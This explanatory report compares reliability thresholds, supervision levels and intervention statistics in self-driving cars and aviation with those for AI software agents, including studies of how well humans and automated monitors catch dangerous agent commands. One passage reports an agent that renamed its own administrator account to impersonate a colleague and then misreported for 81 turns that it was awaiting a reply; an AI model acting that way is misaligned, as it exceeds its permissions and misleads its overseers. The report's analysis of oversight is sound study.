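# Reliability thresholds in driving automation and aviation, and whether they apply to software agents

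## What is a reliability threshold for working without a human supervisor?

A reliability threshold is the highest rate of failures of a given severity at which people let a system work without a supervisor. A supervisor is a person who can stop, correct or approve what the system does. People in driving and aviation have worked on such thresholds for decades because a machine's mistake in either field can kill. Companies now face a related decision about software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system.

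### Software agents and their supervisors

Definitions of an agent differ mostly in wording. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Neither definition includes a chatbot that only answers questions.

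Handling refunds is one of OpenAI's examples of work an agent can do. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund policy, instructs the payment system to return the money and replies to the customer. A language model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so programmers don't fix the sequence in advance.

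A person can supervise this agent in four ways. They can watch it work and take over in real time. They can approve actions before they happen, for example by releasing a refund that the agent has prepared. They can check results afterwards, perhaps by reading a sample of yesterday's refunds. Or they can step in only when the agent asks for help with a case that the policy does not cover.

These arrangements have different weaknesses. A person who takes over in real time must pay constant attention and react quickly. Approval protects the shop only if the approver reads what is on the screen, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems. Checking afterwards helps with harm that someone can still undo. The shop may recover money sent to the wrong customer, but it cannot recall a home address that the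 agent has emailed to a stranger. When the person only answers requests for help, the agent has to detect trouble itself, and the person doesn't find out about the errors it misses.

As people gain experience, they also shift from approving each action beforehand to intervening while the agent works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of every action. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. These findings come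 from one company's product, used mostly by programmers, who can test what the agent produces.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy, according to whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. They argue that the level is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, because a developer can make a strong agent consult its user before every action or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. A threshold therefore applies to an agent together with its tools and its supervision. A shop can also remove supervision in stages, for example by no longer approving refunds under twenty dollars while an auditor still checks a sample of them every week.

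### Failure rates, exposure and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. The glossary of the engineering textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* lists hours, cycles and operations as possible units of exposure. Road safety statistics mostly use miles, and aviation uses flight hours. For AI systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls, and complain that operators seldom record any of them. Without that record, nobody can calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents. Twelve wrong refunds in a month would be a serious problem for a shop that handled a hundred requests but a minor one for a shop that handled a million.

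Engineers often express high success rates as a number of "nines". Google's *Service Level Objectives* calls 99% two nines and 99.999% five nines. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

The amount of failure a given number of nines allows depends on what is counted. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a 99.99% target, which allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year if measured by time. Google mostly counts successful requests instead, because a service that runs all over the world is nearly always up somewhere. By that measure, a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them daily and still meet the target. Four nines can therefore describe a service that is down for most of an hour once a year or one that never goes down but fails a small share of requests every day.

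Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and in his experience each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. He recalled getting through two or three nines in five years at Tesla, though he was vague about the count. This is an engineer's recollection, but it helps to explain why a car that drove him around Palo Alto without a fault in about 2014 was still years away from being a product.

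### How errors compound over a task

For agents, the choice of unit matters even more because one task contains many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any single error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of t steps is then pᵗ. An agent that is right on 99.9% of its steps would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

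| Success per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 10 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. The length in steps is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. An agent that succeeds at 99.9% of steps can complete a task of about 693 steps at a 50% success rate, about 105 steps at 90%, and only 10 steps at 99%. Sinha and colleagues see reason for optimism in this arithmetic, because a small gain per step greatly increases the length of task an agent can complete. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases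 the length at a 50% success rate from 69 steps to 693.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often a person must check the agent's work. If each step is 99.9% reliable and the user wants each stretch between checks to be 99% reliable, a person must check every 10 steps, or 10 times in a 100-step task and 100 times in a 1,000-step one. Even this is enough only if the person finds and repairs every error.

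Real agents do not always fit these assumptions. Many errors are recoverable. An agent that searches for the wrong order number may get an empty result and try again, in which case pᵗ is too low. The error rate may also rise as the task goes on, which would make pᵗ too high. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running-sum exercise and found that accuracy per turn fell over a long run, even when they had corrected the whole history. Accuracy fell further when they planted mistakes in the history. Those mistakes did not have this effect on newer "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

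*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) fitted curves to the results of nine models on synthetic tasks. A pᵗ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Several of the models were small or old, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the accuracy levels.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and argues that this makes long tasks exponentially worse than the formula for independent errors predicts. But correlation alone does not have that effect. If the average error rate stays the same, correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs finish without errors. Long tasks do worse than predicted when the error rate rises during the task. If a single error makes the task fail, only the error rate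 before the first error matters. The formula is best used as a first estimate, and an agent's reliability on 100-step tasks is best measured by running it on tasks of that length.

Errors per action may be the wrong measure of an agent's reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong. The harmful error rate was therefore about 2% per action, but 100% per outside change and per task.

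Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. These extra steps may make a struggling agent's error rate per step look better. Elapsed time is also a misleading measure. As Patel remarked to Karpathy, an agent that writes code without pause would do seven years' worth of work, with as many chances to err, in much less than seven years.

### The three parts of a threshold

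A usable threshold needs a severity, a rate and a unit of exposure. For example, a shop could allow no more than one payment to the wrong person per 100,000 refunds. It could set a much looser limit for a milder failure, such as one needless handover to staff per 20 requests.

A single success rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Suppose two agents each handle 10,000 refund requests a day and succeed on 99% of them, so they would tie on a leaderboard. When the first agent fails, it passes the customer to a member of staff, and 100 people a day wait longer than they should. The second agent sends 100 payments a day to the wrong account.

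Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They score safety separately, by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Four low-severity breaches therefore count as much as one high-severity breach. That may be tolerable for a shop's refunds, but it would be a poor way to judge an aircraft. Aviation sets a separate limit for each class of severity, down to about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

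Current advice on agents tends to leave out part of a reliability threshold. OpenAI tells developers to keep people overseeing sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This sensibly accounts for severity but gives no rate or unit, so developers can't tell when to stop supervising these actions. Feng and colleagues propose a test that starts with no user involvement and adds more until the agent's success on a set of tasks passes a threshold T. This test specifies a rate and a unit but doesn't account for how severe a failure would be.

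How reliable an agent must be depends on how it is supervised. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but it may be unacceptable if it works alone. Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim needs a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under them, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the model or its tools change. A success rate measured on domestic orders in one language is weak support for letting the agent handle international orders unsupervised.

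### Why people turn to cars and aircraft

Driving and aviation have written rules about what a machine may do and who must watch it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) points to the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that a graded scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for agents. Both fields also publish statistics on accidents and exposure, so outsiders can calculate accident rates. Both have also removed human operators. Airliners that once carried a flight engineer now fly with two pilots, and driverless taxis carry passengers.

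Karpathy said that many of his intuitions about AI come from self-driving, which he considers a useful analogy. He argued that mistakes have serious consequences in both self-driving and production software, and that the possible damage from software is "almost unbounded". Remote centres support driverless cars, and he suspected that the cars still depend on people whom the companies have moved out of sight, though he said he did not know the details of how Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, runs its service.

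The comparison is imperfect because driving is one job among thousands, as Karpathy also said, and software work can go wrong in far more ways. Patel objected from the other direction that today's models start with much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building, so agents could reach high reliability sooner. Karpathy agreed only in part. Neither man's view settles which methods from driving and aviation (levels of supervision, counts of human intervention, comparisons with human crash rates, targets for the probability of failure) still work for software agents, which have open-ended tasks and run as many copies that can fail together.

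## Who must be watching at each SAE driving level, and can people do it?

The best-known scale of supervision comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving features into six levels according to what the person does and what the system does. SAE published the first version in 2014, taking most of the scale from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a top level for full automation.

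### The terms behind the levels

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, planning manoeuvres, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time, so a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address is not driving.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work, such as road type, weather, speed, place and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

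Fallback is the response when a fault prevents the system from driving properly or when the vehicle leaves its design domain. A person can respond by driving on or stopping the vehicle. An automated system responds by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. A faulty driverless car in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help. If there is no shoulder, it might have to stop in its lane.

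Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A system that drives well through a motorway traffic jam may still need a person to steer around a crash scene.

### Who does what at Levels 0 to 5

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
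| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but it recognises only some road hazards. The driver therefore has to watch constantly and step in without waiting for a warning.

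At Level 3 the system also watches the road. The person may look away but must be ready to drive when the car issues a request to intervene. SAE International calls this receptivity and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also react to obvious mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes.

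At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. The car may still prompt the passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if nobody responds, it reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. A car that can do this in most situations but sometimes depends on a person is still Level 3. Remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere gives the car guidance, does not change the level, because the car still does the driving.

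A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, so it has no design domain to leave. It may still have to stop at a flooded road.

### Why "Level 4" does not mean "reliable enough"

None of these definitions contains a failure rate. SAE International says that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of a system's performance. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests to verify the level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level, and someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as its fallback.

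A higher level does not imply better technology. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed course, with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather needs far more capable software. Two driverless taxis could also have the same level and design domain even if one crashed a hundred times as often as the other.

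SAE International calls the combination of a level and a design domain a "usage specification". To turn this into a reliability threshold, a regulator would have to add a failure rate for each severity and a unit of exposure.

The level does, however, determine whose failures matter. At Level 2, safety depends on the driver noticing what the system misses. At Level 3, it depends on the system detecting its own limits in time and on the person responding when asked to take over. At Level 4, the system must handle these situations without human help. Safety at Levels 2 and 3 is therefore limited by how well people do these jobs.

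### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually study the Level 3 handover in driving simulators, where they measure takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines this as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving, and treats it as the minimum a car must allow. A driver who gets less time may be unable to take over safely.

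*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 people in 18 simulated scenarios that varied how far the driver could see, the gap to the vehicle in front and that vehicle's acceleration. The mean reaction time was 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds, and none of the three factors changed it significantly. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 90 metres in that time. If the reaction times followed a bell curve, roughly one in 40 would exceed 4.4 seconds. The time participants needed to control the car, measured separately, did depend on the gap and on the behaviour of the vehicle in front.

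Other experimenters have allowed more time, depending on what the driver was doing. Participants in *Highly automated driving* could read a text on a side screen and had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car gave people who had been asleep in a reclined seat 30 seconds' notice, then stopped by itself if necessary. A Level 3 car may also have what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane when the person ignores a request, so stopping this way does not necessarily make a car Level 4.

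These experiments show that people can usually respond within seconds to an alarm they have been told to expect. They provide little evidence about how a driver who hears one alarm a year would respond, and none about failures that trigger no alarm.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

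The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second at that point, to avoid braking for false alarms and let the operator take control.

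The operator was looking down until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she had spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

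The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator.

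The NTSB drew on research in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, as well as a single crash, to judge how well people monitor machines. It concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to supervise more reliable systems less effectively.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds. Supervision can therefore improve, although Uber needed more staff and equipment to monitor the operators.

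The NTSB described the test car's system as Level 4 by intent. Under SAE International's rules, having a test driver does not lower the level, because the level describes the design of the finished product. The car could therefore be labeled Level 4 even though the safety of everyone around it depended on the test driver paying the kind of constant attention that Level 2 requires.

### How well people check software agents

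Users of software agents face a similar problem when they approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer would have approved those, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look harder at larger decisions, though some may have preferred a different approach.

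Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

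The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. If a refusal from either the testers or the check had stopped a command, 89.6% would have been stopped, barely more than with the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, the decline fits the research on complacency.

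The experiment may understate how careful people are with their own projects, because the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, and it made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. The company found the same pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

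People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Checking every step is less practical in a long task.

Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they are still paying attention. But interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch, because people also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much.

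### What a reviewer catches

If an agent errs on a share e of its tasks and its reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the share of tasks with errors that reach the outside world is e × (1 − c).

Suppose an agent errs on 2% of tasks and an alert reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Then 0.6% of tasks still go wrong (2% × 0.3), and an agent without a reviewer would need an error rate of 0.6% to match this. Now suppose the developers reduce the agent's error rate to 0.5%, but the reviewer has become bored and catches only 20% of the errors. Then 0.4% of tasks still go wrong (0.5% × 0.8).

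The table applies these numbers to 10,000 tasks and adds two further cases. All of the rates are illustrative.

| Agent and reviewer | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Tasks reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, alert reviewer (catches 70%) | 200 | 140 | 60 | 71 |
| 1% errors, bored reviewer (catches 20%) | 100 | 20 | 80 | 500 |
| 0.5% errors, bored reviewer (catches 20%) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
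| 0.5% errors, no reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |

A better agent can lead to worse results. When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the reviewer loses interest, the number of errors that get through rises from 60 to 80. A team that tracked only the agent's error rate would mistake this for an improvement.

At an error rate of 0.5%, the unreviewed agent makes 50 errors, fewer than the 60 that the shop accepted when it started. Removing the reviewer still adds 10 errors, and the reviewer has to read 1,000 cases to prevent each one. This review is probably a waste of time if the errors are clumsy replies to customers, but it may be well worthwhile if they are large payments to strangers. The shop could have the reviewer check only large refunds.

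The testers in Anthropic's experiment let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. An unsupervised agent would therefore need to issue only 13.6% fewer dangerous commands to be as safe as one they supervised. To match an agent supervised by the automated check, it would need to issue 89% fewer. "As safe as with human approval" can therefore be a very low standard. Before adopting it, a developer needs to measure what share of errors the reviewer catches, and could do so by planting known errors among the real cases, much as Anthropic did.

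The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch and never rejects good work. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, although a reviewer may be much better at spotting a refund of $9,000 than a refund sent to the wrong account.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Scales of automation are older than driverless cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels for software agents with one agent and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

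| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests searches and writes summaries |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but cannot directly take over |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the format of the final report |
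| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, which supports their claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy but very little power.

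*Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the view that autonomy is separate from capability with that of Morris and colleagues, who link higher levels of autonomy to progress towards more general AI. The two views are partly compatible, because capability limits which levels are sensible and the developer chooses among them.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that adds user involvement until an agent passes. This blurs their own distinction because the test partly measures capability. An agent that could pass alone would rank as L5 even if its developer had built it to request approval.

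They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal.

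Such a certificate would show how much an agent involves its user but, like an SAE level, would not include a failure rate. An agent could ask for approval at every point its certificate required and still prepare the wrong refund each time.

### What replaces the design domain and the fallback

The levels on the two scales do not correspond. A Level 4 car needs no person to step in, while an L4 agent still relies on its user to approve important actions and help when it gets stuck. In that respect, the L4 agent is closer to a Level 3 car. Describing an agent as "Level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is specified.

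In the certificates, the technical specification and the operating environment take the place of the design domain. Feng and colleagues write that an agent could need a new certificate if it gains a tool that can alter a database, or if it moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. But this describes the agent's software surroundings rather than the requests it receives. The refund agent's environment stays the same when a customer threatens to sue or asks about a gift that somebody else paid for. A closer equivalent of the design domain would also list the kinds of request the agent may handle, although such a list is difficult to write for open-ended work.

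The limits also need enforcement. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor the limits of their design domain and prevent operation outside it. The shop would need a separate check that sends unsuitable requests to staff before the agent acts, because a certificate on file would not stop the agent from accepting them.

The user is the fallback for an L4 agent, and there is usually more time for the handover than in a car. A refund, for example, can wait until Monday for someone to review it. But the agent must detect when it needs help, and Feng and colleagues list determining when to seek approval as an unsolved problem. An L5 agent must handle obstacles alone, by retrying or finding another route. That makes it less cautious than a Level 4 car, which stops when it cannot continue safely.

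If the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent falls back to asking its user for approval. In Anthropic's own experiment, however, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. A user who is prompted only after repeated blocks may be more alert than one who has just clicked through fifty routine prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

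The L5 observer's off switch is the scheme's closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition. But it depends on the observer noticing the problem, and switching an agent off doesn't necessarily leave its work in a safe state. If the refund agent stops after sending the money but before recording the payment, an employee may pay the customer again. To stop safely, the agent would have to finish or reverse the payment, record what it had done and pass the case to an employee.

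## What do counts of human intervention in self-driving cars show?

Test drivers take over from a self-driving car when they think it is about to make a mistake. From 2014, California required companies to count these takeovers, and the average distance in miles between them became the best-known public measure of how close a car was to working without a supervisor. The state stopped requiring the count in April 2026.

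### How the reports worked

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads. Permit holders had to report their disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving during a test, once a year. The definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered switches made because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. It included switches started by either the car or the driver.

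For each disengagement, companies reported the type of road, who or what had initiated the switch to manual control, and a plain-language description of the cause. They also reported how many miles each car had driven itself each month, so anyone could calculate the miles driven per disengagement.

Much of the companies' driving never entered these reports. They exclude simulation, private roads, other states, systems below SAE Level 3, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A company's most reliable cars therefore left the statistics once they began carrying paying passengers. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for the year to November 2025. By February 2026 its whole fleet was driving over four million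 miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

### The figures from 2017 to 2025

The DMV archives its reports after two years and supplies them on request (Tan, 2022, *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*). The older figures in the table come from accounts published at the time: The Robot Report for 2017, Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) for 2018, and Claims Journal for 2019. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which reproduces the DMV's mileage and counts. Where both the mileage and the count are available, dividing one by the other gives the published average.

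| Company | Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2017 | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 |
| Waymo | 2018 | – | – | about 11,000 |
| Waymo | 2019 | – | – | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 2019 | – | – | 12,221 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

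Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose by less than half between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 it ran a small service for about 1,500 people in suburban Phoenix, usually with a test driver in the car. By early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 driverless rides a week. The disengagement figures don't reflect most of that change.

Some of the averages rest on very little driving. Tesla reported a single 12-mile journey in 2019, with no disengagements. Zoox's 2025 average looks three times as good as Waymo's, but it comes from only 20 disengagements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. That interval doesn't account for any differences between the roads where the two companies tested.

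Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treated the fall in Nuro's average from 2,044 miles between interventions to 646 as evidence that its cars were not ready for the taxi service it was planning with Uber. The group was also fighting a ballot measure that Uber had filed to limit its own liability. The average alone does not show whether Nuro's software got worse, the company moved to harder streets, or it told its drivers to be more careful.

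### Why the average misleads

Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub that companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. Waymo replayed each situation in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Sometimes nothing would have happened, but in other cases the car would have drifted out of an empty lane or hit something.

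Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles and meets 100 situations that would worry a nervous driver. In 10 of them, it would crash if nobody intervened. The table shows how the same car would score with three different people at the wheel.

| Test driver | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: takes over whenever worried | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Perfect judge: takes over only when needed | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
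| Inattentive: misses half of the dangerous situations | 5 | 20,000 | 5 |

The car scores ten times worse with the cautious driver than with the perfect judge, though it is the same car and nobody is hurt in either case. It scores best with the inattentive driver, but crashes five times. No real driver can match the perfect judge, because the other 90 situations look dangerous until they have passed.

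Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that counting interventions created an "odd incentive" because drivers who felt judged by the count might hesitate to take over. This is a serious objection to using the count as a safety measure, because the Tempe crash showed that a late reaction can be fatal, and a company that rewards its drivers for not intervening can expect more late reactions.

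Where a company tests affects its disengagement rate as much as its drivers do. Cruise did all of its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs or on freeways, where people need to intervene less often. If a car averages one disengagement per 20,000 miles on freeways and one per 2,000 miles in the city, and does 80% of its driving on freeways, its overall average is about 7,100 miles per disengagement. If the company then shifts its testing so that only 20% is on freeways, the average drops to about 2,400.

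That is a fall of two-thirds, close to Nuro's, with no change in the car. Even if engineers halved the disengagement rate on both kinds of road during the move, the average distance between disengagements would still fall to about 4,900 miles. A company could avoid this drop by staying on easy roads, but its engineers would learn less.

The definition also left companies to decide when safe operation "required" a takeover. A strict reading would exclude many precautionary takeovers, but the DMV later described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies could have read the rule differently and reported different numbers for the same driving.

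The companies' attitudes to the figures varied. Waymo published a blog post about its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018, then said a year later that the metric provided no relevant insight into what its system could do. In January 2020, just after a year in which Cruise's average had more than doubled, Kyle Vogt of Cruise wrote that it was a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, found some of these objections valid and others disingenuous, because companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough. The DMV said it had never meant the reports to be used to compare companies. People used them that way anyway because, as far as Claims Journal could find, the United States had no other standardised public measure.

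Very large differences in disengagement rates were still informative. Apple averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018, while Waymo averaged 11,000. A nervous driver or a difficult route might explain a tenfold gap, but is very unlikely to explain one this large. The statistic could show that a car was far from ready, but not which of two good cars was safer or when either could drive without a human.

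### What replaced disengagements in 2026

The DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that test drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons when it has not failed. That argument was right, although the companies had an interest in ending a statistic that made some of them look bad.

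Five kinds of data take its place.

| Data | What companies report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a person in the car because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilised vehicles | Cases in which a driverless car gets stuck, including whether a person had to drive it |
| Hard braking | Braking in tests that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
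| Crashes | Crashes in California that federal rules already require companies to report |
| Miles travelled | Miles driven in automated mode |

The police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to start filing the new reports on failures, immobilised vehicles, braking and mileage.

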